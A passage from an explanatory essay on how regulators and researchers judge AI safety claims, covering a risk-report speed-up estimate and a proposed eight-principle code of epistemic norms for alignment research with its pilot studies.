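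A claim can meet one of these requirements without meeting another, as with Anthropic's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research. A regulator deciding whether to watch the company more closely wouldn't need to know whether the true figure was slightly above or below the warning threshold of two. So METR's figure of 1.97 could be good enough for that decision, provided other researchers accepted how METR calculated it.

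But the public, who are exposed to the risk, can't see the redacted evidence and so can't tell whether anyone has protected their interests. A regulator could help by showing the evidence to experts with no ties to the company and publishing their conclusions. It wouldn't have to publish the technical details.

Knowledge good enough for one decision may be inadequate for another. A nearly twofold speed-up might justify closer monitoring, but would not by itself justify a worldwide ban on advanced AI. A regulator under pressure from companies or campaigners may also describe a convenient belief as serviceable. People who assess AI systems directly still have to check whether the belief is well supported.

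### A code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026 by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, sets out a code of conduct with eight principles. The code is partly a response to Ahmed and colleagues' findings about trust and reputation.

| Principle | What researchers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Register their plans in advance and release code, data and models, or explain what they are withholding |
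| Full reporting | Publish failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest |
| Proportionate claims | Claim no more than the evidence supports |
| Independent verification | Have an outside team try to overturn any major safety claim |
| Care of materials | Keep labelled versions of data and models that other people can find and use |
| Organised scepticism | Publish attempts to break a result and reward people who find flaws |
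| Uncertainty accounting | Maintain a list of assumptions and unknowns, with an estimate of the remaining risk |
| Epistemic hygiene | Separate speculation from fact |

In the paper's guide for scoring research, the last principle becomes "decision relevance", which requires authors to say what decisions their results can support. Both versions of the principle describe good habits, but a researcher could have one without the other.

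The demands would increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would have to do little more than label it as conjecture, list the uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Claims used to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles. Researchers could still withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive material, but a committee with at least one outside member would have to approve this. Its members would sign a public record of what kind of material was missing and when they would reconsider. If the code had applied to Anthropic's risk report, readers of the public version would have known that only METR and other insiders could see some of the examples.

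A lottery would also select some major safety claims for independent checking, so that a company couldn't submit only its strongest results. A favourable verdict would then be more informative than one from a review whose scope the company had chosen.

The code would do less to guard against people thinking alike. If two separate teams had the same blind spots, their agreement would still count as independent verification. The code also assumes that the stakes are very high and requires reviewers to treat every safety claim as though it were false. A sceptic who considers catastrophe far-fetched might accept most of the principles but reject that burden of proof.

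Navaie argues that the code is needed partly on the basis of a pilot study of ten papers on alignment. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie takes this as a sign that such checks can't be common. But a paper can't cite a check done after its publication, so the study may have missed some. Navaie also classified all ten papers alone. A larger study, with a second person classifying the papers, is under way.

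In a separate trial, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second person scored three of them, and the two agreed on 83 per cent of the 24 scores. This suggests people can apply the guide fairly consistently, though the sample is very small. The paper says that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but its own figures give an average of about 0.6, the same as for transparency. Only full reporting and uncertainty accounting scored zero throughout.

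Nobody has yet tested whether following the code makes research more reliable. Navaie proposes comparing projects that adopt it with similar projects that don't, to see whether their results replicate more often. It is also unclear whether companies would accept the code. A company that adopted it alone would have to do extra checks while its competitors moved faster, so Navaie wants conferences, funders and regulators to require it.
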